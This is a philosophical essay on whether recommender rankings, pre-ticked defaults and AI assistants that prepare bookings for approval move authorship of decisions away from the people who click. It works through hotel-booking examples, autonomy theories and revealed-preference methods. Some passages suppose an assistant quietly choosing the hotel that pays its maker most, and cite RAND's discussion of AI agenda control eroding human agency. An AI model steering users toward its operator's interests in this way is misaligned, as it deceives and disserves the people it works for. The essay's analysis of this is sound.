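# Whether recommender systems and default settings change who decides while people still click and approve

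## The claim that a person can click without deciding

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond to them. A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Both are common in shopping, travel and news, and more recently AI assistants have begun preparing whole actions for a person to approve. Philosophers and policy researchers disagree about how these systems affect the person's part in a decision. Some hold that people can keep clicking and approving even though the decision has, in substance, stopped being theirs. Others hold that the same systems mostly help people get what they wanted.

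Suppose a traveller needs a hotel in Lisbon for two nights. She enters her dates on a booking site, which shows her a ranked list of several hundred hotels. She looks at the first five or six, likes the second, and books it. The payment page has a pre-ticked box for €14 cancellation cover, and she leaves it ticked. A month later she needs a room in Porto and asks an AI assistant, which searches, picks a hotel, fills in her details and shows her a summary with a button marked "Approve". She reads for a few seconds and presses the button. Nobody forced her to make either booking, but it is less clear how much of each she decided, and this is where people disagree.

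### How the options reach the screen

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on recommendation and authenticity, describes the usual steps in building a social media feed. Software first removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. It then generates candidates by cutting perhaps millions of items down to about 500 that might interest the user. It scores each candidate and puts them in an initial order by score. Finally, it rearranges the list as a whole, for instance to break up a run of posts from one creator. The hotel site can work similarly, dropping properties with faked photographs, narrowing the city to a few dozen hotels with free rooms, scoring those, and spreading out the ones that belong to the same chain.

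The scoring step deserves a closer look, because the order comes mostly from there. Brown reproduces a simplified formula for a social feed:

Value = 1·Pr(like) + 3·Pr(comment) + 10·Pr(share) + 4·(expected dwell time) − 6·Pr(fake account) − 7·Pr(low-quality news) − 10·Pr(clickbait)

Pr stands for an estimated probability, and dwell time is how long the user stays on the item. The estimates for likes, comments and shares rest mainly on what this user and similar users did before, but the people who run the platform choose the weights in front of them. In an invented example, two posts have equal dwell time and no penalties. For post A, the probabilities of a like, a comment and a share are 0.30, 0.02 and 0.01, which gives a score of 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.46. For post B they are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, which gives 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.55. Post B ranks first, although the user is three times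 as likely to like post A. If the platform lowers the weight on sharing from 10 to 3, post A scores 0.39 and post B scores 0.34, so post A ranks first even though the user's tastes haven't changed. A hotel site would score other things, such as the chance of a booking and possibly the commission each hotel pays, but the order would still depend on weights that somebody sets.

The tick in the cancellation box is the simplest kind of default, the same for every customer. Other defaults repeat the person's last choice, and some are predicted from data about the person, which makes them hard to tell apart from recommendations. A form can also have no default and require the person to choose before continuing.

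The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the terms "choice architecture" and "nudge" in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or much changing incentives, and it must be easy and cheap to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. The ticked box counts as a nudge if a single tap clears it, but not if clearing it takes three screens and a telephone call. The definition doesn't require a nudge to benefit the person it influences, although Thaler and Sunstein had that use in mind. A place near the top of a list also fits the definition, and data can continuously adjust the list to each individual, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls a hypernudge. Steering is the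 broadest term and covers any influence of a system's design on which option a person chooses, whether intended or not, helpful or harmful.

### The argument

Writers who think that authorship can move in this way rarely set their reasoning out in steps. It goes roughly like this:

1. The system fixes which options the person sees, in what order, and what happens if she does nothing.
2. The outcome depends on those settings.
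3. The author of a decision is the party on whose aims and reasons the outcome depends.
4. The click or approval, and the person's experience of giving it, are the same whether the outcome depends on her aims and reasons or on someone else's.

Therefore the authorship of a decision can move away from the person without anyone noticing.

Premise 1 is mostly true of the booking site, though filters, a search box and a "sort by price" button give the traveller some control. It is more fully true of the assistant, which has reduced the list to a single hotel before the traveller sees anything.

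Premise 2 is an empirical claim that will be true of some choices and false of others. If the traveller had been set on the guesthouse where her sister once stayed, a different order would only have meant another minute of scrolling. If she would have booked another hotel under a different order, with the same hotels available, her choice was frame-dependent. Her choice of insurance was also frame-dependent if she would not have ticked the box had it been empty. One purchase can include both kinds of choice, such as a hotel she would have found under any order and insurance she has only because the box was already ticked.

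Premise 3 is philosophical, and there are rival theories of what makes someone the author of a decision. Even if we grant it, there is a gap between it and premise 2. Settings have no aims of their own, so showing that the outcome depends on them does not show that it depends on somebody else's aims, unless the settings reflect those aims. An alphabetical list also affects which hotels people book, but no one would conclude that they have stopped deciding for themselves. The missing assumption is easy to justify where the weights favour hotels that pay a high commission. It is much harder to justify where the ranking puts quiet streets first because this traveller has always booked on them, since the settings then reflect her own aim.

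It is not always possible to find the other party, either. Graff, in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, disputes the common view that troubling online influence is a form of manipulation. He argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, and that in many cases of algorithmic curation nobody can identify one. This helps the argument's defenders, who no longer need to show that someone meant to manipulate the traveller, but it also makes the conclusion stranger. If the order came from weights that a team once tuned for some broad measure of engagement, and no one ever had a view about hotels in Lisbon, the traveller may have lost some authorship that nobody else gained. The conclusion above is therefore only that the person loses some authorship, whether or not anyone else gains it.

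### What "without changing observable behaviour" can mean

People who make this claim often add that observable behaviour does not change. This can mean several things, and the argument is sound on some readings and incoherent on others.

The claim may mean only that the click looks the same whether or not the person has decided. A traveller presses the same button whether she has compared twelve hotels or just taken the second on the list, and a record of the click would not show which she had done.

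The claim may mean that people can choose the same option for different reasons. Two travellers might both book the Hotel Miramar, one because she wanted to be near the station and checked the map, the other because it was high on the list. If the list had been in a different order, the first traveller would still have booked the Miramar, but the second would have booked another hotel.

Or it may mean that the overall pattern of choices stays the same, so that as many travellers buy the cover, and as many book each hotel, however the site is arranged. This is false as a general claim. Suppose the site shows a ticked box to 10,000 customers and an empty one to another 10,000, and 6,000 of the first group end up with cover against 2,000 of the second. Anyone who compares the two groups can see the change in behaviour. These figures are made up, but experiments on defaults and ranking do find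 such differences, though their size varies widely. This reading is also hard to reconcile with premise 2, because if outcomes depend on the settings, changing the settings ought to change the outcomes. Both could be true only if individual changes happened to cancel out, with as many people moving from the Miramar to its neighbour as moved the other way.

So a defender of the argument should give up the claim about patterns, and can do so without weakening the argument, because premise 4 requires only that the act be the same. The traveller and anyone looking over her shoulder see one click under one arrangement, but the company that runs the site can see thousands of clicks under several arrangements and may be able to detect the shift.

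This modest reading is almost a truism, however. A click looks the same whether or not the person has decided, just as a signature looks the same whether or not the signatory has read the contract. The substantive part of premise 4 is the claim that being steered feels no different from deciding, which needs psychological evidence.

### Who holds the view, and who disputes it

One recent name for this claim is the "autonomy paradox", which Tony Bader, a consultant on AI and public policy, gave it in a paper for the journal *AI and Ethics*. His post *Behind the Paper* argues that people feel more autonomous than ever because platforms constantly offer them personalised choices, but that the same personalisation steers them. In his account, a gap grows between experienced autonomy (how far people report that a choice was free and their own) and their actual control over how their preferences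 form. Because the influence is invisible, people go on attributing the decisions entirely to themselves, and responsibility stays with them. In *The autonomy paradox*, a second piece written for the World Economic Forum, Bader extends the idea to approval, arguing that by the time a human approves, AI has already ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default.

By Bader's own account the idea grew out of reading and everyday observation and did not come from a single experiment or dataset. It is best taken as a thesis still in need of evidence. One of the observations behind it is weaker than it looks. He was struck that platforms seemed to know what people would click before they did. But a waiter who brings a regular customer's usual coffee has predicted the order without steering it, and good prediction is compatible with a choice that is wholly the customer's own. (The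 phrase "autonomy paradox" has a second use. *The autonomy paradox*, a study of AI and political behaviour, applies it to AI systems that make political participation easier while weakening independent judgement, or support reflection while limiting people's ability to act on it.)

Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon, of the research organisation RAND, have modelled how AI could erode human agency. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), which Homeland Security Newswire carried under the same title, Boudreaux warns that there may be no clear moment when people lose agency, and that the change could feel like a convenience. The interview distinguishes three mechanisms. Automation can remove people from decisions, AI systems can in effect become members of the group that decides, or AI can exercise "agenda control" by shaping which options people see without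 casting a vote. Agenda control goes further than the steering Bader describes. He stresses that no options were removed, whereas under agenda control some options are absent and people do not know of them. A booking site does both. Anyone who scrolls can still find the hotels on page four, but a hotel that the software left out when it chose its candidates may never appear.

Boudreaux would watch for trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of tasks they hand over. A low override rate is hard to interpret, because people also seldom override good recommendations.

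Other writers apply the idea to weightier decisions than choosing a hotel. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for choices that transform a life, cannot be undone and leave the chooser still thinking about the rejected alternatives. Ji argues that AI systems can preserve the appearance of such a choice while weakening the agency a person needs to become capable of making it. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, examine how decision support affects the autonomy of professionals such as doctors and judges, whereas much earlier work asked about the people affected by their decisions. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, thinks that nudging at the scale of AI could end in "a kind of soft totalitarianism". He does not conclude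 that people should do without AI agents, because he thinks they would then be overwhelmed by choices.

The opposing view starts from that concession. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point out that people ordinarily associate a loss of autonomy with coercion, brainwashing or impairment, and that it is unclear whether online recommendations are similar to these or closer to word of mouth. Recommendations can spare people an unmanageable number of options. Where they bring choices closer to a person's real interests, as a health recommender might, they could even enhance autonomy. Brown observes that people have always taken jobs, chosen restaurants and gone on dates on the advice of others, and that doing so is usually rational. On this view, a traveller who takes the second hotel on a list that has served her well before is using a tool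 sensibly.

Brown's own verdict on recommender systems is mixed, and it shows the limits of comparing them to a friend's advice. Advice helps most when people know why they are getting it, and recommenders seldom explain their rankings. They also go by what people click, which can differ from what people would, on reflection, want to want. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* distinguishes tools by what they do. Early flight instruments augmented a pilot's senses, later ones proposed corrections, and the autopilot carried out the corrections while the pilot supervised. The traveller's list is nearer to the instruments, while her assistant is one step short of the autopilot because it still needs her approval.

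The opposing side also makes the more general point that no arrangement of options is neutral. A printed brochure has a first page, and a clerk at a tourist office mentions some hotel before the others. Premises 1 and 2 can be true of the brochure and the clerk as well as the website, and if they were enough to move authorship, hardly anyone would ever have been the author of a choice from a list. The argument therefore has to rest on whose aims the arrangement follows. For the Lisbon list, this depends on whether the order would have changed if the traveller had wanted something else, and whether it would have changed if the hotels had paid different commissions. On many sites, the answer to both questions could well be yes.

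## What it takes to be the author of a decision

According to premise 3 of the argument, the author of a decision is the party on whose aims and reasons the outcome depends. Most of the relevant philosophy is about autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes, roughly, as the capacity to live by motives of one's own, free of manipulation and similar distortions. Some philosophers say that freedom concerns particular acts while autonomy describes a person as a whole, according to an older version of the entry, which cites Gerald Dworkin. We therefore have to adapt a theory about whole persons before we can apply it to a single decision, such as a hotel booking, and some theories still work better than others after that change.

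Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Algorithms*, sort the main accounts by whether they take autonomy to be freedom of choice, authenticity or responsiveness to reasons. Joseph Raz's account is closest to freedom of choice, though it requires more, and Harry Frankfurt's and Dworkin's belong with authenticity. We can add counterfactual control to this list, because the argument about recommender systems relies heavily on it.

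### A life partly of one's own making

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz wrote that an autonomous person is "part author of his own life". He was evaluating people's lives, and he thought the capacity to choose was valuable only because exercising it is valuable. According to Burra's *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (2016), Raz held that such a life requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

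Raz illustrated adequacy with two imaginary people. The Man in the Pit has only trivial choices, such as when to eat and sleep. The Hounded Woman shares a desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so she can think only of staying alive. Neither is autonomous. An adequate range must include large matters such as careers and friendships as well as small ones, and enough variety for people to use the capacities they have a natural drive to use. It must also leave a person more than one way to keep the life she has. If someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless he obeys, his options are inadequate even though he could live well enough without the piano.

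A hotel site will almost never fail this test. Several hundred hotels are plenty for two nights in Lisbon, and so are thirty. If the software silently left out the guesthouse that would have suited the traveller best, the remaining list would still be adequate. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, thinks this standard is too low and argues that we should ask which range of options is best for the person, in which case the missing guesthouse matters.

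Raz's condition of independence is more relevant to the booking. Burra explains that coercion and manipulation subject one person's will to another's, and that manipulation can do this without removing any options. Two people might face identical choices, one because somebody deliberately interfered and the other because of natural conditions, and Raz held that only the interference always invades autonomy. So if a company pre-ticks the cancellation cover because it knows that tired customers won't notice, it may invade the traveller's independence even though one tap would clear the box. A ranking produced by weights that nobody aimed at anyone would not invade it. Graff points out that nobody can find a manipulative intention behind much algorithmic curation, so many cases fall outside Raz's condition.

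### Endorsing one's own desires

Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as smoke, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires, such as wishing one didn't want to smoke. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire move one to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has a second-order volition against taking the drug but takes it anyway. His "wanton" has desires but no second-order volitions, and doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt concluded that a person enjoys freedom of the will when "he is free to will what he wants to will" (quoted in University of Notre Dame teaching notes).

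Dworkin applied a similar structure to autonomy. One of his examples is Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas to be released. The ropes limit what Odysseus can do, but they serve his own view of which of his desires he should act on.

The traveller probably has no view about whether her liking for the second hotel on the list should move her. Read literally, this account has the odd result that she is a wanton about hotels, and that most of us are wantons for most of the day. A more sensible test is whether she would endorse the desire if the question came up. She probably would endorse wanting a clean room near the station, but she may well not endorse paying €14 because she failed to look at a box.

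*Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom* (Christman, 1991) raises a deeper difficulty. Conditioning can shape a person's values as well as her desires, and then her endorsement is a product of the same process it is supposed to check. Later accounts therefore add the historical question of whether the person could reflect on a desire as it developed, and encourage or resist it.

### Responding to reasons

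Other philosophers, including John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who wrote mainly about moral responsibility, consider whether a person's way of deciding responds to reasons. According to Rydenfelt and colleagues, people are autonomous to the extent that their considerations, desires and emotions respond to a sufficiently diverse range of reasons. To apply this idea, we keep the traveller's way of deciding fixed and change the facts. Suppose a review of the second hotel had mentioned bedbugs, or the price had been €300. If she would have noticed and rejected the hotel, her way of deciding responds to those reasons. With the cover, it may not respond to any reasons, since she might have left the box ticked at €14 or €19. When she approves the assistant's booking after a few seconds, she would probably catch a wrong date but might miss that the hotel is four kilometres from the centre.

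This account handles small decisions well and allows for degrees of authorship. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as a reason. Rydenfelt and colleagues interviewed eleven editors, technologists and other figures in Finnish news media about personalised news in 2021. Several ran into this problem because they wanted to respect readers' choices but thought readers were not always the best judges of what is important. One editor-in-chief valued the traditional newspaper because it gives readers things they did not know were relevant to them. A personalised front page could therefore give readers more freedom of choice while making them less responsive to reasons. The interviews show how people who run such systems think, but they did not include readers, and editors have an interest in believing that readers want editors to choose for them.

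### Counterfactual control

A person has counterfactual control over an outcome if she would have got a different one had she wanted it. We can write the outcome as *o = f(p, s)*, where *p* is what she wants and *s* is the settings, meaning the options, their order and the default. In this notation, counterfactual control means that *o* changes to match *p* when only *p* changes. This can be true of a booking even if, as in Premise 2, *o* also changes when only *s* changes.

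Suppose the traveller wants a hotel near the station, but could as easily have wanted a pool, a price under €80 or a quiet street. With the list as it is, she would have found what she wanted in three of these four cases, but not the quiet street, because the site has no information about noise. If she still wants to be near the station but the list order changes, she books the Hotel Miramar under two of four possible orders and the Estrela, which is also near the station, under the other two. So she books a hotel near the station because she wants one, but which of the two she books depends on the order of the list.

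The fractions depend on which alternatives we count. If we had added six wishes about breakfast, three out of four might have become nine out of ten. The fractions illustrate that control has degrees, but they don't measure it.

### Four hard cases

The accounts mostly agree about ordinary bookings. The table shows whether the person is still the author under each account in four less ordinary cases. The philosophers did not discuss the cases in this form, so these verdicts are extensions of their views.

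| Case | Raz | Endorsement | Responsiveness to reasons | Counterfactual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend picks the shortlist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the list follows her tastes |
| She knowingly delegates | Yes | Yes, of the delegation | As far as she would notice a bad result | Yes, for what her instructions cover |
| A system stands by to intervene | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| She endorses what only the ranking produced | Yes, unless someone manipulated her | Depends on the version | Partly | Not over which hotel |

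A traveller in Porto asks her friend Inês, who lives there, where to have dinner. Inês names three restaurants out of several hundred, and the traveller picks one. Inês has removed far more options than any ranking does, yet it would be strange to say that the traveller hasn't decided where to eat. Inês would have named other places if the traveller were vegetarian, and the traveller can ask her why she chose these three. Brown illustrates the value of reasons with a partner who asks whether to take a new job. "You should" is of some use to her, but "you'll cut your commute time in half" gives her something to weigh.

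Now suppose that Inês's brother owns all three restaurants. The food is good and the traveller enjoys her dinner, but Inês was partly trying to help her brother. The traveller has as few options as before and only Inês's aims have changed, so her aims must be what makes us hesitate. If we condemn recommender systems merely because they shorten the list, we must condemn the honest Inês too.

**Knowing delegation.** The traveller tells her assistant to book somewhere quiet in Porto for under €120 without showing her any options. Like Odysseus, she has decided in advance how a later decision will go. She can endorse this arrangement, but she can hardly endorse a desire for the particular hotel the assistant picks, since she has never heard of it. Some of the Finnish editors similarly thought that a reader exercises her autonomy when she chooses a newspaper, and that the detailed choices then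 fall to journalists. Rydenfelt and colleagues found that these editors applied a stricter standard to readers' own choices when algorithms were involved, and many counted such a choice as the reader's own only if she had explicitly selected the type of content.

If fourteen hotels meet the traveller's instructions and the assistant picks the one that pays its maker the most, she is the author of "quiet and under €120" but not of the choice among the fourteen. *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems*, which includes a case study of a video recommender, warns against treating algorithms that represent third parties' interests as impartial extensions of the self. Delegating to a loyal agent does extend a person's aims, but the traveller may be unable to tell whether hers is loyal. Her right to cancel the booking gives her formal authority over it, but not necessarily real authority, meaning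 effective control.

**The system that stands by.** Frankfurt invented the original version of this case in a 1969 paper to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, he first imagined a man who faces a threat but acts for reasons of his own. That man could still have defied the threat, though he would have suffered badly for it, so the example was not decisive. In the next version, Black wants Jones to do something but waits, and will step in only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing.

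In the hotel version, suppose the site's operator wants to fill the Miramar. If the software detects that the traveller is about to book elsewhere, it will mark every other hotel as sold out. She books the Miramar because it is near the station, so the software never acts. She has no counterfactual control, because she would have got the Miramar whatever she wanted. But she chose it for her own reasons and endorses the choice. *Responsibility and Control*, an article in the *Journal of Philosophy*, explains such cases by arguing that factors that would have stepped in, but didn't, played no part in the actual decision.

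Philosophers still dispute such cases. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* claims that anyone persuaded by Frankfurt has accepted a bad argument. Even if Frankfurt was right about responsibility, something may still be wrong with the site. Republican theories of freedom, such as Philip Pettit's, count a person as unfree when others could interfere with her at will, whether or not they do. It seems best to say that the traveller is the author of this booking but that her authorship was insecure.

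The case also shows that premise 3 is ambiguous. "The outcome depends on her reasons" can mean that her reasons explain the outcome, or that different reasons would have produced a different outcome. Usually both are true, but here only the first is. Premise 3 is more plausible on the first reading, and counterfactual tests are then good but fallible evidence of authorship.

**The endorsed ranking.** In this case, nobody is standing by to intervene. The traveller books the Miramar because it was second on the list. If the hotels had been listed in a different order, she would have booked the Estrela and been equally happy. When asked a week later, she says sincerely that the Miramar was just her sort of place.

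If endorsement is enough, the traveller is fully the author of her decision. Frankfurt's own wording is stricter. In a passage that course material from Pomona College quotes, he says that a person may lack freedom of the will when the match between his will and his second-order volitions "is not his own doing but only a happy chance". This is true of Frankfurt's willing addict, who is glad of his craving but would have been moved by it even if he had hated it. Frankfurt held that the addict's will is not free, but that he still takes the drug of his own free will because he has made the desire his own. By analogy, the traveller might book freely without having controlled which hotel she came to want.

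On the account based on reasons, much depends on whether she had a reason to prefer either hotel. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser used the word "picking" for selecting between options that one has no reason to rank, such as identical tins of soup. If she had no reason to rank the Miramar and the Estrela, she has lost very little, because the order settled something her reasons did not. If the Estrela was better by her own standards and she would have seen this had she compared them, she has lost more, and being content later doesn't restore it.

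### Recommenders and what people want to want

The traveller with the Miramar was lucky that she could endorse what the list led her to choose. Brown argues that social media recommenders are likely to lead people to choices they don't endorse. He says authenticity has at least two dimensions, volitional alignment and self-understanding. Volitional alignment means acting on desires one endorses, and self-understanding includes knowing what those desires are.

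Brown argues that recommenders damage alignment by relying on clicks and viewing times. Suppose someone scrolls past one video and stops for twelve seconds on another. She may have liked it, or it may only have caught her eye and she would rather see less of that kind. She may have been watching in order to despise it, or her husband may have been talking to her and she wasn't watching at all. A system that records only the twelve seconds can't distinguish these cases. Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observers cannot infer people's preferences from their choices alone.

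Brown also cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Although they weren't paid to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they want to. It is weaker evidence about recommenders, because this part of the experiment gave people more control over their time but didn't change the ranking. The problem of signals may also be avoidable. Brown suggests that platforms could survey users or let them choose between feeds, though he admits that many users ignore the controls they already have.

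The same systems can help with self-understanding. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who defer to algorithms about what is in their own minds give up the job of making up their minds. Brown replies that the software prompted a question, which House answered herself instead of deferring to the software.

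But House could have been misled. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must behave like a conservative and distances herself from her family. In fact, the system was mainly responding to the London neighbourhood she lives in, and an explanation of why she was seeing the posts would have spared her the mistake. Giving users more control would not necessarily help in the same way, and could prevent discoveries like House's, since she is unlikely to have asked for that playlist. So a recommender can weaken someone's authorship of what she watches tonight and still leave her better able to make later decisions, including much larger ones.

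### Decisions about an unfamiliar future

If we judge authorship by endorsement or counterfactual control, we assume that the person already has preferences or values to compare the outcome with. This is reasonable for a weekend in Lisbon, but much less so if the traveller is wondering whether to move there. She can't know beforehand what living in Lisbon would be like, and living there may change what she cares about.

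Ji is concerned with decisions of this size and compares three of Ullmann-Margalit's terms, "opting", "converting" and "drifting". In opting, a person sees the change as something to take up as her own. In converting, she is coerced into adopting a new outlook. In drifting, she becomes committed through a series of small steps before she realises it. The terms describe how someone enters a future and don't predict whether she will like it, since a person who drifts can end up happier than one who opts.

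Ji argues that an illusion of opting arises when AI-mediated choices look like opting but work more like conversion or drift. The traveller might ask an assistant to rank six cities for a move. It puts Lisbon first with a score of 87 out of 100, then finds her a short let and a desk in a shared office. She approves every step. After eighteen months she has a lease and a Portuguese tax number, and can't say when she decided to emigrate. She had plenty of options throughout, and nobody coerced her. Ji calls the danger "algorithmic compression". The traveller would have received a coherent, finished-looking plan before she had time to test the idea, hear objections and change her mind. The score adds to the problem because it makes a question about what sort of life she wants look like a forecast.

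Ji argues conceptually and doesn't measure how often this happens. People drifted abroad long before there were assistants, and an assistant that asked her at the sixth month whether she meant to stay could interrupt the drift. But Ji does show, as the hotel cases don't, that with very large decisions the question is partly whether the person had a chance to form the aims the outcome was supposed to depend on.

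### Shared and partial authorship

A decision often has more than one author, but the phrase "the party" in premise 3 implies that there is always exactly one. When a couple buy a flat, both are authors of the decision, because if either had wanted something else, they would have bought another flat or none. Raz's phrase "part author" already allows for this. A better version of the premise would be that a party is an author of a decision to the extent that the outcome depends on that party's aims and reasons.

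On this version, there is no fixed amount of authorship to divide, so a person can lose some without anyone else gaining it. Influence by others does not by itself reduce a person's authorship. Inês had a large influence on dinner, but she used it to serve the traveller's tastes, and the traveller had at least as much say over what she ate as if she had wandered the streets alone. When a person's part in a decision does shrink, it may shrink in only one respect.

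Many philosophers would extend the point about brochures and clerks from the traveller's options to her wishes. Rydenfelt and colleagues report that feminist critics find traditional ideals of autonomy too individualistic, because relationships and social commitments shape the self that does the reflecting. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that even Raz's account is deeply relational. Parents and friends told the traveller what a good holiday is long before any website did, and her wish for a quiet street may come from her mother. So she can't stop being the author of a decision merely because her wishes or options came from an outside source. Rydenfelt and colleagues criticise a well-known account of online manipulation, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, because it seems to count any influence on people's reflection as manipulative.

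The reply is right about sources, but influences still differ in other ways. One is what they would lead the traveller to choose if her interests conflicted with the recommender's. An honest friend and a commission-driven list may recommend the same hotel for years, and we can tell them apart only by asking what each would recommend if the best hotel for her were not the best for the recommender. Another is whether the traveller can correct the influence, by asking for reasons, looking further or changing her mind later. Her reaction to learning what influenced her also matters, although it is a less reliable sign. Someone may be embarrassed to find that she chose her career because of a television series, but the choice was still hers. The discovery counts for more if it gives her a reason she would have acted on at the time.

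Suppose the Miramar is second on the list because it pays the site 18 per cent commission, while the Estrela pays 12 per cent and is on page three. If she has no reason to prefer either hotel, the site's interest in commission has settled only something her own aims left open, and she has little to complain about. But if the Estrela is just as near the station and €20 cheaper, and she would have taken it had she seen it, she has played a smaller part in the decision. She is still the author of the decisions to go to Lisbon and stay near the station, but the site's interest determined which hotel she paid for, against her own preference.

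She also loses money here, but she could lose part of the decision without losing any money. A site with data showing that she drank too much might leave out every hotel with a bar without telling her. That could well be good for her, but it would still take part of the decision away from her.

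## Why a click does not show who decided

Nobody can tell from a booking whether the traveller would have preferred the Estrela. The site records the hotel she chose, its place in the list, whether she has cover and when she paid. Companies still use such records to work out what their customers want, relying on an idea economists call revealed preference.

Revealed preference means inferring what people want from what they choose. If a customer could have tea or coffee at the same price and takes coffee, an economist concludes that she prefers coffee. Paul Samuelson proposed the approach in 1938, and it appeals because it relies on what people do rather than what they claim. Recommender systems apply it on a huge scale. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll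 and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). This kind of ranking treats engagement as a sign that the user wants to see the tweet.

### One record, several histories

Three customers book the Miramar on a day when it is at the top of the list, and all three pay for cancellation cover. Marta compared twelve hotels the night before and wants the cover because her father is ill and she may have to stay at home. Jonas also compared the hotels but never noticed the pre-ticked box for the cover. Priya took the first hotel she saw and paid without reading the rest of the page. Their booking records are identical, although Marta decided on both the hotel and the cover, Jonas decided only on the hotel, and Priya hardly decided on either.

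A log of scrolling and viewing times would not show who decided, for much the same reason as in Brown's example of the twelve-second video. Marta booked in forty seconds because she had already compared the options on another device. Priya took ten minutes because she couldn't find her bank card.

Researchers who study online courses have the same difficulty. In *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026) object that these researchers often infer a student's agency from engagement, such as clicks and time on task. A student who works through every exercise the software picks will look active and self-directed, even if she had almost no say in what she studied. Borchers and his colleagues searched one conference series and found ten relevant studies, none of which measured agency separately. They suggest asking who can start, veto or override each decision,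 which a count of clicks doesn't show.

Marta would have made the same choices under another order or default, but Jonas's cover and both of Priya's purchases depended on how the options were presented. The record of what the three did on this page can't show what they would have done on a different one.

### Comparing people under different defaults

A site can't show Jonas the page for the first time twice, but it can show different versions to different customers. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, developed a method for working out some people's preferences when choices vary with the way the options are presented. A working-paper version appeared in 2018. For a choice between two options, Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

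1. The default does not change which option a person prefers.
2. Which default a person sees has nothing to do with what she would choose. Assigning defaults at random guarantees this.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
4. Nobody moves against the default, in the sense of choosing A only when B is the default and B only when A is.

The fourth assumption still allows people to reject a default. It rules out only contrary people, whom a default pushes towards the other option.

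Suppose 2,000 people must choose between A and B, and none of them would reject an option just because it is the default. A random half see A as the default, and 800 of them end up with A. The other half see B as the default, and 400 of them end up with A. Those 400 rejected the default to get A, so they would also have taken A if it had been the default. So 40 per cent of people choose A either way. Similarly, 200 people rejected A when it was the default, so 20 per cent choose B either way. The remaining 40 per cent take whichever option is the default.

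Among the consistent choosers, then, 40 out of every 60 prefer A, which is two thirds. In general, if a share *a* of people choose A when A is the default, and a share *b* choose A when B is the default, the share of consistent choosers who prefer A is

*b* / (*b* + 1 − *a*) = 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) ≈ 0.67.

The method doesn't require observing anyone twice, but its results apply only to groups. Of the 800 people who ended up with A when it was the default, half would have chosen it anyway and half were following the default, though the records don't show who belongs to which half.

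If the fourth assumption is false and some people choose against the default, two thirds becomes a lower limit on the share of consistent choosers who prefer A. Suppose 10 per cent of people are contrary in this way. The same totals of 80 and 40 per cent would then come from 30 per cent who always choose A, 10 per cent who always choose B, and 50 per cent who follow the default. Three quarters of the consistent choosers would prefer A. The share rises because contrary people make the options look more evenly matched than they are.

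The third assumption matters more for authorship, and it fails if something pushes people in the same direction under both defaults. Suppose both versions of the payment page show a red warning about travellers who lost their money. A customer might buy the cover under either default because the warning frightened her, and the method would count her as preferring it. Her consistency shows that the default did not determine her choice, but something else on the page may have.

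### The people who follow the default

The method reveals least about the 40 per cent who follow the default, and they are the people whose role in the decision is most in doubt. The data are compatible with any share of the whole population preferring A, from 40 per cent if these people all prefer B to 80 per cent if they all prefer A.

The 40 per cent may also be indifferent. Goldin and Reck do not test for this, because they assume that everyone strictly prefers one option. But someone who doesn't care whether she gets A or B may well take the default, just like someone who wanted B and missed the box. The indifferent person is only picking, whereas the other has ended up with the wrong option. Goldin and Reck also mention the view that people whose choices vary with the presentation have no preference that ought to count, in which case there is nothing more to discover about the 40 per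 cent.

People can also follow a default for different reasons. Goldin and Reck describe one model in which some people are passive by disposition or because they lack experience, and another in which people weigh the effort of choosing against what is at stake. Suppose a traveller would be €3 better off without the cover but would gladly pay €5 to avoid thinking about insurance, so she leaves the box alone. This is closer to delegating a small decision than to Jonas's oversight, but either model could produce the figures of 80 and 40 per cent.

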